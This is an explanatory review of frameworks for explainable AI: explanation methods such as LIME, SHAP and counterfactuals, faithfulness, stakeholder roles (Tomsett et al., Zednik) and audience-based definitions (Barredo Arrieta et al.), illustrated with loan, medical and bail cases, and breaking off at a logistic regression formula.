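# Audience, stakeholder, ecosystem and argumentation frameworks for explaining AI decisions

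## Explaining an AI decision and the basic concepts

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It first attracted interest in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that followed rules supplied by human specialists. Interest faded, then returned once models trained on data began to influence decisions about credit, medical care and parole. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a review of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) date the topic's wider spread to 2017.

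Most of this work has produced explanation methods, which are procedures for extracting information about a system and presenting it to people. These methods do not determine who needs an explanation or what they need to know, so several groups of researchers have proposed frameworks for deciding whom an explanation should serve and what it should contain. A refused loan is a useful case for comparing these frameworks. Lenders have long scored applicants by formula, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* that lenders have a legal duty to give rejected applicants reasons.

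### How a model becomes opaque

A loan-scoring model is a mathematical function that takes facts about an applicant and estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay. To build a modern one, software fits the function to records of past borrowers, adjusting the numbers inside it until its estimates match what those borrowers did as closely as possible. Chen and colleagues used records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, for roughly 10,000 homeowners who applied for a line of credit. Each record contains 23 features, such as the number of months since the last late payment, and also shows whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind at any point in the first 24 months.

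If the function is a simple sum that adds points for each late payment and for a short credit history, a loan officer can redo the calculation on paper. A deep neural network combines the 23 inputs into intermediate numbers, then keeps combining the results through several layers. Large networks contain millions of these internal values. The bank's engineers can print them all and may still be unable to say why this applicant scored badly, because no single value corresponds to a reason.

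A model can be opaque because it is secret, not only because it is complex, as Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Even a three-line scorecard is opaque to a loan applicant if the lender treats it as a trade secret. Publishing the model would remove the secrecy, but a complex model would still be hard to understand.

A transparent model is one that people can understand by reading the model itself, although definitions of "transparent" and the related term "interpretability" vary. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, count linear regression and decision trees as examples, but note that a regression becomes harder to follow as variables are added. Chen and colleagues built a transparent model for the FICO data from tables of points. One of the 23 features is an outside agency's risk estimate, where a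 higher number means lower risk. An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets 1.799 points of risk from that feature, and one with 81 or more gets −1.094. The points are combined into ten partial scores and then into the final risk, and anyone can inspect every step.

This model classified 73.8 per cent of unseen applications correctly, compared with 72.2 per cent for an eight-layer neural network with the same inputs. Rudin argues that such results are typical when the data have meaningful, well-organised features, and concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on transparent models. Baker and Xiang, however, describe simple models as often too limited for complex data. The evidence on credit records seems to favour Rudin, but many lenders still use models that are complex, proprietary or both, so the applicant's problem remains.

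Opaque models need post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, sort explanation methods by two further distinctions that recur throughout the literature, their scope and the access they need to the model. A local explanation covers a single output, such as one applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers the whole model and might show that late payments weigh more than income across all applicants. A model-agnostic method needs access only to inputs and outputs, so it can work on a model whose internals are secret, as long as it is allowed to submit queries.

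### Three ways to explain one refusal

The most common kind of post-hoc explanation for a loan model is a feature-relevance score, a number for each input that shows how far it pushed the result up or down. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on the idea that even a complicated function looks roughly straight over a small enough stretch. LIME generates many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g mimics the scoring model f close to the applicant, π defines "close", and Ω penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of features.

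*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the prediction one would make without knowing anything about the applicant, and adds the features one at a time, measuring how much each shifts the prediction. Since the order matters, it averages over all orders. In an invented model with two features, the base risk is 20 per cent. Knowing only the applicant's income raises the estimate to 30 per cent, knowing only the late payments raises it to 40, and knowing both raises it to 70. If income comes first, it accounts for 10 points and late payments for 40. If late payments come first, they account for 20 points and income for 30. The averages are 20 points for income and 30 for late payments, which add up to the 50-point rise from the base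 risk. With 23 features there are more than eight million combinations to evaluate, so software often estimates the averages from a sample.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, without explaining how the model works. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. In the paper's definition, all other variables stay constant, and an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. Someone has to decide how to compare the sizes of different changes, because a £15,000 rise in income and two fewer credit cards have no common unit.

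A lender can also explain the refusal by pointing to similar past cases. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) contains a table that lists the current applicant above the most similar earlier applicants. The model predicts that the current applicant will default. Their accounts have been on file for 29 months on average, their outside risk estimate is 61 and their last late payment was seven months ago. The first earlier applicant has the same three figures and did fall seriously behind. The second has the same risk estimate and an average of 36 months on file. The model predicted default for that borrower too, but they kept up the payments. The current applicant could cite this second case to dispute the refusal.

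### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. An explanation can match the model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race, although both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with. A second model that relied on race could therefore agree with the first about most people, and would yield the explanation that a defendant scored badly because he is black. This explanation might predict the first model's output fairly well, but it is false as a description of what that model computed. An explanation of a lending decision would be unfaithful in the same way if it cited the applicant's postcode when the model never received it.

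Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of opaque models must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model. This is a strong argument against using a simpler model to explain the whole of an opaque one, but it has less force against local methods. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only that a LIME explanation match the model's behaviour near the one applicant, and they concede that it may fail even at this where the model is highly non-linear. A counterfactual describes what the model itself would do if an input changed, so one can check it by entering an income of £45,000 and seeing whether the model grants the loan. However, it covers only that change and does not explain how the model computes its decision.

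### How people explain things to each other

Faithfulness concerns how an explanation relates to the model. Much of the groundwork on how an explanation relates to its recipient, the person or agent who is given it, comes from the social sciences. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain events to one another. He argued that XAI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

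Miller found that people's explanations are selective. People attribute the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to its faulty seals. The explosion also needed oxygen, but they leave that out because oxygen is present at every launch. A refused applicant likewise expects one or two causes out of the 23 features. Explanations are also contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. An applicant may be asking why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it, why it refused them but accepted a neighbour, or why it refused this year but said yes last year, and each question has its own answer.

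Finally, explanations are social, in that people fit them to what they think the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report on a school fight and had to explain why a certain George had assaulted someone. They chose different causes depending on whether they believed their listener knew about George himself or about the circumstances of the fight. (Miller lists a fourth finding, that citing causes works better than citing probabilities.)

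These findings are about conversation between people, and they do not directly show how software should explain decisions. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation across written scenarios that included a refused loan. Contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or the most understandable in general, and ratings varied with the person and the situation. The study measured reactions to imagined decisions, so it is weak evidence about real applicants, but it is a reason not to treat any one style as the default. Miller also warns that when an explainer aims to win trust, a persuasive explanation may serve that aim better than the one most likely to be true, and a bank could easily have that aim.

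### Many correct explanations

Explanation methods often give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work, and that they had no principled way of resolving them. Some of these conflicts come from how the explanations are computed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a credit model that rejects an applicant with high confidence. One run of SHAP highlights the amount of credit and her existing credit lines, while a second run on the same model and applicant highlights her savings, current account and credit history. SHAP has a single correct answer by definition, so a larger sample should make the two runs agree.

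Other disagreements between explanations would remain however much computing was used. The same applicant might have got the loan with a higher income, a smaller request or a longer credit history, and all three counterfactuals can be true. Whoever issues the explanation can then choose the most convenient one, a practice examined in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). The type of model can also affect the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets and found that models of different types can make identical predictions while their feature-relevance scores differ systematically. A bank that replaced one such model with another would refuse the same people but give them different reasons.

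More than one explanation of a decision can therefore be correct, and the choice among them depends on the recipient and the purpose. Wachter and colleagues list three things an applicant may want: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change next time. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. In a credit example from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the model refuses an applicant but accepts the same person if the requested amount goes up by 38. This is absurd as advice but excellent grounds for a complaint, since asking for more money should not make a borrower safer. An engineer looking for faults in the model would want to see it too.

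Explaining an AI decision involves choosing who receives the explanation, what purpose it serves and what it contains. Four frameworks address different parts of this choice. In 2018, Tomsett and colleagues addressed the recipient by distinguishing the roles that people and other agents can hold in relation to a machine learning system. In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defined explainability relative to an audience, so whether a system counts as explained depends on who receives the explanation. Langer and colleagues addressed purpose in 2021 by asking what each stakeholder (anyone who builds, uses, deploys or regulates a system, or is affected by it) wants from the system and how an explanation could help satisfy that want. Prakken and Ratsma addressed content in 2022 with a model that explains an output through arguments for and against it, based on earlier cases with known outcomes.

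## Tomsett et al.'s six roles around a machine learning system

An explanation that helps the engineer who built a diagnostic system may mean nothing to the patient. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that whether a system is interpretable depends on who has to interpret it. They acknowledge that others had made this point before, and add a list of six roles that people and organisations can hold around a machine learning system, as a guide to what each of them needs to know. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly argues that research on interpretability is more useful when it names its audience and the decisions it should support.

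In the 2018 paper, a machine learning system is one or more models together with their training data, interface and documentation. Different organisations may own different parts. The machine learning ecosystem is the system plus all the agents that interact with it or are affected by it. An explanation is information from the system about the cause of an output. An interpretation is the understanding an agent gains from explanations.

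Explainability is how far a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and transparency is how far it discloses its internal workings and training data. Interpretability is how far a particular agent can understand and use this information. For example, if a diagnostic system prints the test results that weighed most in each diagnosis, its explainability does not depend on the reader, because everyone gets the same printout. But the system is more interpretable to a doctor, who can use the list to spot an error, than to most patients, who cannot. Tomsett and colleagues do not say how to treat an explanation that is clear and usable but unfaithful to the model. This is a gap because post-hoc methods often only approximate the model.

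### The six roles

The researchers developed the roles by discussing many scenarios and drawing on earlier literature. One agent can hold several roles. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is operator, executor and decision-subject, because they enter the destination, choose a route and have to drive it. In web advertising, the site hosting the advert is operator and executor, while the visitor is only a decision-subject.

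| Role | Who holds it | Goal | Needs explanations of outputs? | Needs information about internals and training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Owners, who hold the intellectual property, and implementers, who design, build, train and document the system | Improve performance, which can mean accuracy, efficiency, safety or less bias | Yes | Yes |
| Operators | Those who enter inputs and receive outputs | Ask the system the right things and pass useful information to the executor | Yes | Only if they need it to make good queries |
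| Executors | Those who use the outputs to make decisions | Make good decisions | Yes | Rarely, unless they are also operators |
| Decision-subjects | Those whom the decisions affect | Learn the reasons, and perhaps challenge or change the decision | Yes | In some scenarios |
| Data-subjects | Those whose personal data helped train the system | Protect their privacy and know what their data do to decisions about others | No, unless they are also operators | Yes |
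| Examiners | Safety testers, auditors and investigators | Check the system's safety, its compliance with rules and its past outputs | Yes | Yes |

Every ecosystem has creators, operators and executors. It has data-subjects only if the system was trained on personal data, and examiners only while someone is inspecting the system.

Data-subjects are the only group for whom Tomsett and colleagues think explanations of outputs don't matter, since these people never see the outputs. They may want to know what happens if they ask for their data to be deleted. A nearest-neighbour model compares each new case with stored records, so deleting a record affects it at once. A neural network keeps the values it learned from that record until someone retrains it. The paper also mentions people with moral concerns about how their data shape decisions about others. That interest is hard to reconcile with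 the table, because learning how a record affects outputs seems to require some explanation of outputs.

### Doctor or patient as executor

In the medical-advice scenario, a doctor enters a patient's data into a system that suggests a diagnosis or possible treatments, then discusses the options with the patient. Most of the roles are easy to assign. The creators are the software company and any doctors and researchers who helped build the system. Earlier patients are data-subjects, and a professional body such as Britain's General Medical Council is the examiner. The doctor is the operator and the patient is the decision-subject.

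Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about whether the executor was the doctor or the patient, and ended up listing both. The doctor uses the system's advice to decide which treatments to propose, and an examiner would hold the doctor responsible, but the patient makes the final choice. If the patient is a child or is not of sound mind, a parent, guardian or attorney may be the executor in the patient's place.

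Suppose the system recommends an aggressive treatment for a terminally ill patient. If the doctor is the executor, the explanation has to help the doctor judge whether the recommendation is medically sound, and a list of the most influential test results might be enough. If the patient is the executor, that list is of little use, because the explanation has to help the patient choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one. The doctor is then the operator, and may have to obtain further explanations whenever the patient asks a question.

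Perhaps the simplest solution is to treat the doctor's choice of what to offer and the patient's choice of what to accept as two decisions, each with its own executor. The framework does not rule this out, but it has no procedure for telling when an apparently single decision should be counted as two.

### Conflicting goals and different access

In the bail scenario, the executor is the judge, who consults a system that predicts how dangerous a defendant would be if released, then decides whether to grant bail and sets the amount. The parties have different interests. The judge wants to decide well, while the defendant may want to challenge the decision, for instance as discriminatory. The software company wants to protect its intellectual property, and the earlier defendants whose records trained the model have an interest in privacy. The judge might find it easiest to use an explanation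 that compares the defendant with similar earlier defendants, but it could expose those people's personal details. Disclosing the whole model would help the defendant look for discrimination but would reveal the company's intellectual property.

Some of these wants are more legitimate than others, so identifying what a role wants does not settle whether anyone should provide it. In the paper's military scenario, the decision-subject is the target of an operation to kill or capture, and would like to know how to avoid recognition by the system.

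Tomsett and colleagues suggest that owners handle such conflicts by giving each role different access. An owner could withhold comparisons with earlier cases from roles that should not see personal data, and limit what anyone except the creators learns about the model's internals. The weakness is that the owner is a party to the conflict. If the bail decision goes to appeal, the defendant's lawyers become examiners, who need information about the model's internals as well as explanations. A company that reserved this information for creators would follow one of the paper's suggestions but go against another, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between them.

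The lawyers also fit poorly in the examiner role, because an auditor is supposed to be neutral while a defence lawyer is looking for grounds of appeal. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) lists legal representatives as a separate group, alongside decision makers and decision subjects, and notes that some developers and users of AI systems exploit opacity to evade liability. Given that risk, it seems sensible to treat a lawyer who acts for one side separately from a regulator.

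*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the same five researchers, proposes giving every role the same three-layer explanation, from which each recipient takes what they need. In its example, a wildlife camera system labels an image "gorilla". The bottom layer, traceability, links the explanation to the model's internal states, for example with a map of the pixels that mattered most. The middle layer, justification, identifies the gorilla features among those pixels. The top layer, assurance, addresses a wider worry with examples showing that the system does not label pictures of humans as gorillas. Developers would mostly use the lower layers and the public the upper ones. Since each layer links to the one below, a sceptical recipient with enough access could trace a reassuring statement back to the model.

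### Reproducing an old explanation

Auditors and investigators often examine a decision long after it was made. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a system must either store its explanations with its decisions or be able to regenerate them, and that a regenerated explanation should be identical to the original. An examiner may also want to ask what-if questions, such as whether the system would have recommended the same treatment for a younger patient. The answer is evidence about the original decision only if the system responds as it would have at the time. This can take considerable resources when a model keeps learning from feedback, because someone has to preserve or rebuild its earlier states.

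Running an explanation method again on an unchanged model may give a different explanation, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* showed for scores estimated from samples, but this depends on how the method is set up. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports on models that detect attacks on computer networks. SHAP and two other methods gave exactly the same result every time when the computation was fixed and deterministic. Standard LIME also produced the same top features on every run in six of twelve settings. The average overlap fell from 1 to 0.575 when the researchers changed how LIME builds and repairs its altered copies of the input.

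An organisation can therefore meet the examiner's demand by storing the original explanation, or by making the computation repeatable and keeping the old model. Identical reruns don't prove that an explanation is good, though, since a hospital that always used the same small sample would keep getting the same inaccurate scores.

### Zednik's four questions

The six roles identify who needs explanations, but not which explanation method would suit each role. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts the roles and tries to match them to methods. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's view that a system is opaque to a person when they do not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be things the person could cite to explain an output, and they differ from person to person. An engineer may need to cite a variable inside the model, while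 a patient needs to cite a symptom.

To sort these elements, Zednik borrows from David Marr, a neuroscientist who proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe Marr's example of a cash register in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. At the computational level, the machine does arithmetic, which is appropriate because shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that execute the procedure. Zednik splits the computational level into two questions, which gives four questions in all, and assigns them to the roles.

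| Question | Marr's level | What an answer describes | Roles that typically ask it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | Which outputs it gives for which inputs | Operators |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | The pattern in the world that its outputs track | Executors, examiners, data-subjects, decision-subjects |
| How does it do that? | Algorithmic | The intermediate states and steps | Creators |
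| Where does it do that? | Implementational | The physical components that carry out the steps | Creators |

Zednik uses "why" in a special sense, in which why-questions require "looking out" at the environment, while how- and where-questions require looking inside the system. Zednik illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. Saying that the network sorted the pictures correctly describes what it did, but explaining why requires saying that it was tracking the weather. Someone can understand that explanation without knowing anything about the network's internal structure.

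Zednik's assignment of questions to roles is less strict than it appears in the table. Data-subjects and decision-subjects may also ask where their data are, because the location determines which country's law applies. In his main discussion, Zednik assigns examiners why-questions, but in his conclusion he also assigns them how-questions. Including how-questions fits the bail appeal better, since lawyers who suspect discrimination may need to check whether the model reconstructs race from other inputs. Zednik restricts decision-subjects to why-questions partly because the provider owns the data structures and processes that handle their data, even though they own the data itself. A defendant could reasonably reply that ownership does not settle what someone needs to contest a decision.

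#### Judging methods by the questions they answer

Zednik then asks which questions three kinds of explanation method can answer. An input heatmap highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, makes such a map by working backwards through a neural network from the output to the individual pixels, giving each unit a share of the responsibility. A heatmap answers what-questions in fine detail, so an operator who sees a strange output can check the most influential inputs first. It answers why-questions only if the highlighted region looks like something a person recognises, such as a 2 in an image that the network classifies as a handwritten 2, or probably clouds in the tank photographs. When the pattern has no familiar shape, Zednik suggests simpler local approximations such as LIME, but warns that they may misrepresent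 the model.

Feature-detector visualisation is a way to look for units inside a network that respond to one recognisable thing. Zednik's example is a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units associated with trees, and could remove or add trees by switching those units off or on, without spoiling the rest of the image. Creators can use the method to answer how-questions and to change what the system does. They can also use it to answer where-questions if identifiable pieces of hardware implement the units. The method fails when the network spreads a feature over many units, which Zednik considers very likely in practice.

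Diagnostic classification can handle features that are spread out in this way. Researchers train a second model to read a specific piece of information from the first model's internal activity. Hupkes and colleagues applied it to networks that evaluate expressions such as (5−((2−3)+7)) from left to right. After reading the 3, a network that works out the innermost brackets first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total and flips signs as it goes should hold 6. The classifiers' readings fitted the running total better. Zednik accepts this as an answer to a how-question, but rates the method below feature detectors because he sees no clear way to use it to change a system's behaviour.

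Two of the researchers behind that study had already helped to show such a way. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied a language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences where other nouns separated the verb from its subject. They trained classifiers to read the subject's number from the model's activity. Just after the subject, they paused the model, compared the classifiers' reading with the correct answer and adjusted the activity slightly towards that answer. The model's accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The procedure needs the correct answer in advance, so it can't simply be used to fix the model's errors. But it shows that the model uses the information the classifiers found, and that changing this information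 changes the output, so Zednik's verdict on diagnostic classification was too harsh.

He was probably too optimistic in concluding that explainable AI seems well equipped to answer the questions stakeholders are most likely to ask. The methods he reviews depend, as he admits, on people recognising what a model has learned, and models often learn patterns that have no name. For large language models, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that explainable AI is still far from accounting for all their behaviour.

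Marr's levels have held up better. Ku and colleagues use them to organise research on language models, and describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. The experimenters had predicted this kind of error from the model's training task, which is to predict the next piece of text. This gives a user a useful explanation of why the count is wrong without anyone examining the model's internals.

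### Gaps in the role model

Tomsett and colleagues call their model a first draft and ask for improvements. They illustrated the roles with scenarios but did not test them with people who hold those roles, so they could easily have missed a need. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes one such need. Finance workers who dealt with customers had to explain an AI system's decisions without being able to see how it had reached them. Some decisions seemed to ignore important circumstances, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster. The workers wanted reasons they could explain in a way that made sense to the customer. In the 2018 model, the operator's main task is to inform the executor, and the operator's goals do not include explaining the result to the decision-subject. Zednik's version does not cover this need either, because it assigns what-questions to operators, and these workers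 were asking why.

The assumption of one system per ecosystem is also dated. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) observe that most modern AI systems are no longer built entirely in-house. They give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains a language model, a second adapts it, and two hospitals supply data for the adaptation. Tomsett and colleagues' definition allows for divided ownership, so this can count as one system with several creators. However, the table then lists needs for creators that no single creator can satisfy. For example, the app's developer may not know that the hospital data overlap with the data used to train the original model, so may not think to check whether the app is overconfident on those records. Hopkins and colleagues also show, with proofs and experiments, that explanations become less accurate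 as they pass along a longer or wider supply chain. One could instead draw a separate ecosystem around each component. Tomsett and colleagues accept that real ecosystems overlap, but do not say what one should pass to another. Zednik takes the ecosystem as given and does not address this question either.

He does partly fill one gap, the lack of any way to choose among explanation methods. His framework rules out a heatmap for a creator who needs to know how a network works, and diagnostic classification for someone who only wants to know what it does. But it offers no way to choose between two methods that answer the same question. If SHAP and LIME give different reasons for one patient's diagnosis, both address the "what" and "why" questions, and the doctor still has to decide which to believe.

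Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that matching methods to questions covers only what people want to know. In her example, an algorithm rejects a job applicant, Nora, because she is a woman. That explanation is accurate, easy to understand and answers her why-question, but she has good grounds to reject it as a reason. She may also want to know why anyone chose gender as an input, who picked the training data, and why a statistical procedure should make this decision at all. Zednik would probably reply that an examiner can use the first answer to expose discrimination. This is true, but his framework only tests whether the examiner obtains the relevant facts. It does not supply the judgement that the reason is unacceptable.

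Kasirzadeh also complains that the six roles omit ethicists, social scientists and policy-makers. Tomsett and colleagues can partly answer this, because a regulator or an ombudsman can be an examiner. Preece and colleagues had already discussed "ethicists", a community in which they include lawyers, journalists and politicians, and had spread its members across all six roles. But if people in every role can share the ethicists' concern with fairness and accountability, we can't infer a person's motive from their role. Creators' motives also differ, since some are developers trying to get a product working and others are theorists trying to understand neural networks in general.

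People in the same role can also differ in what they know. Zednik mentions differences in training, background knowledge and preferences but deliberately sets them aside. An experienced oncologist and a newly qualified doctor may both be executors and need quite different explanations of the same recommendation. This problem later led Suresh and colleagues to propose an alternative to role lists.

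## Arrieta et al.'s definition of explainability by audience

In their 2019 review, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defined explainability as dependent on the recipient, so a bank that calls its scoring system explainable must also say to whom. Tomsett and colleagues, by contrast, treated explainability as a property of the system and let only interpretability vary with the person.

### From a dictionary entry to a definition

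Arrieta et al. began with an earlier definition by David Gunning, who ran a programme on explainable AI (XAI) for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Gunning defined XAI as techniques that let people understand, trust and manage AI systems. This definition leaves out other reasons for wanting an explanation, such as checking whether a model is fair. Defining explainable AI only as AI that explains how it works would be broader, but would not specify what the explanation is for or what counts as one.

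Arrieta et al. therefore turned to the Cambridge Dictionary, where an explanation consists of details or reasons that serve "to make something clear or easy to understand". In machine learning, the "something" is how the model works. Which details or reasons are suitable, and whether they make anything clear, depends on the audience. For example, a coefficient for late payments is a reason to a statistician but a meaningless number to most applicants. Arrieta et al. concluded that the definition had to mention the audience, by which they mean people's cognitive skills and goals. Under their final definition, an AI system is explainable to a given audience if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

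Both steps of this argument are hard to deny, but the wording is ambiguous because "to make" can express an aim or a result. If the aim is enough, a bank has an explainable system even when it sends every applicant a well-meant printout that none of them can understand. The second step of the argument suggests that the result matters, in which case someone has to find out whether the applicants understood. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit that understanding is hard to measure objectively, and propose measuring how far a technique simplifies the model or its outputs. But this measure leaves out the audience, because halving the number of layers in a neural network may not help an applicant understand it. Later in the review they call for tests of the audience's satisfaction, trust and mental picture of the model, but leave other researchers to design them.

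The definition also does not explicitly require an explanation to be faithful. The review lists an older notion of explainability, which requires an explanation to be both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible to people, but the new definition includes only comprehensibility. Accuracy seems to be implied, since a false account cannot make a system's functioning clear, but an applicant who finds an account clear has no way of telling whether it is true. The researchers do recognise an "approximation dilemma", in which an explanation must be simple enough for its audience without losing the model's essential features. They do not say which requirement should give way when an explanation can't meet both.

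### Five audiences and nine goals

The review distinguishes five audiences:

- domain experts who use the model, such as loan officers
- people affected by its decisions
- managers and executive board members
- regulators
- the data scientists, developers and product owners who build it

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* condenses nine stakeholder profiles by Suresh and colleagues into four similar groups, and draws partly on the review to summarise what each group wants. According to this 2022 paper, developers want to improve the product and find new uses for it, while experts want to trust the model and learn about their own field. Auditors check that the model complies with the law. Affected people want to understand their situation and verify that the decision was fair. Langer and colleagues adopted the review's five groups for their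 own model.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also surveyed the literature for researchers' reasons for wanting explainable models. They sorted these reasons into nine goals and identified the main audiences for each.

| Goal | What people should be able to do | Main audiences | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Judge whether the model will act as intended | Domain experts, affected people | 9 |
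| Causality | Find relationships in the data that might be causal | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Transferability | Know the model's limits and reuse what it has learned | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Informativeness | Relate the model's output to the decision they face | All | 111 |
| Confidence | Check that the model is robust and stable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
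| Fairness | Detect bias and unfair use | Affected people, regulators | 14 |
| Accessibility | Help to improve the model without technical training | Product owners, managers, affected people | 31 |
| Interactivity | Adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, affected people | 8 |
| Privacy awareness | Find out whether the model has captured private information | Affected people, regulators | 1 |

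The review covers about 400 publications, but only 134 different works appear under these goals, 111 of them under informativeness. This goal is so broad that almost any paper on explanation could be listed under it. The aim of many of these papers was just to extract information about a model's inner relations. Only one work is listed under privacy awareness, which Arrieta et al. describe as "almost forgotten".

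These counts reflect what researchers wrote in technical papers, so they are poor evidence of what the audiences want. Transferability has more than three times as many references as fairness, more likely because the field has mostly served its own members than because refused applicants care little about fairness. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) observes that XAI methods were designed mainly to help data scientists understand and improve their models. It instead derives its audiences from legal requirements, and includes consumer organisations and complaint-handling staff among those who need explanations about affected people's cases. *Information That Matters* (2024) studied people's information needs more directly, by recruiting participants with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers and the counsellors who advise them.

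Some needs are missing from the list altogether. None of the nine goals is to contest a decision, although fairness comes close. The 2022 framework had to take that purpose from Suresh and colleagues, along with the wish to know how one's data are used. The assignments are also questionable in places. Confidence is a goal for everyone except affected people, but an applicant who has just missed the cut-off has an obvious interest in how stable the score is. (Baker and Xiang complain that the review overlooks the use of explanations in making systems robust. This is a little unfair, since robustness is part of the confidence goal and the review discusses how explanations can help both attackers and defenders.)

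The goals can also conflict. An explanation that helps an applicant understand the relations inside a model may also reveal to outsiders information about the people whose records were used to train it, or expose knowledge that the company regards as confidential. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe both dangers and ask for more research, but they do not rank the goals or say whose should prevail.

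### Levels of transparency and families of explanation

The rest of the review is mainly a map of methods. Its first division is between transparent models and models that need post-hoc explanation. Transparency comes in three levels, each stricter than the one before:

- A model is *algorithmically transparent* if people can work out mathematically how it turns any input into an output.
- It is *decomposable* if, in addition, every input, parameter and calculation makes sense without further tools.
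- It is *simulatable* if a person can also think through the whole model unaided.

A decision tree can be at any of these levels. Suppose a lender uses a tree with three questions about income and late payments. A loan officer can work through it in their head, so it is simulatable. If it grows to 200 branches, the officer can still follow each branch but can't keep the whole tree in mind, so it is only decomposable. If the branches then test complicated combinations of variables, the tree can be understood only through mathematical analysis. These levels also depend on the audience, because the people who use the model have to understand its variables. The three-question tree would stop being simulatable for an applicant if one of the questions was about "revolving utilisation".

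The review sorts post-hoc techniques for opaque models into six families. *Text explanations* give reasons for a model's output in words or symbols, and *visualisations* plot its behaviour, often after reducing many variables to a few. *Local explanations* cover a limited region of the model, such as applicants similar to the one refused. *Explanations by example* select representative cases from the data. *Explanations by simplification* approximate the model with a simpler one, and *feature relevance* scores each input's influence on the output.

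The families overlap because they are based on different criteria. Text and visualisation are formats, "local" describes scope, and simplification is a procedure. Arrieta et al. point out that LIME, for instance, is both a local explanation and a simplification. They mention elsewhere that counterfactual explanations can help users understand a decision, but they don't give them a family of their own. This is a notable gap for anyone designing explanations for loan applicants.

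### Logistic regression for an expert and a layperson

The researchers' best illustration of their definition is logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a borrower will default. It estimates the probability of default, p, from a weighted sum of the inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

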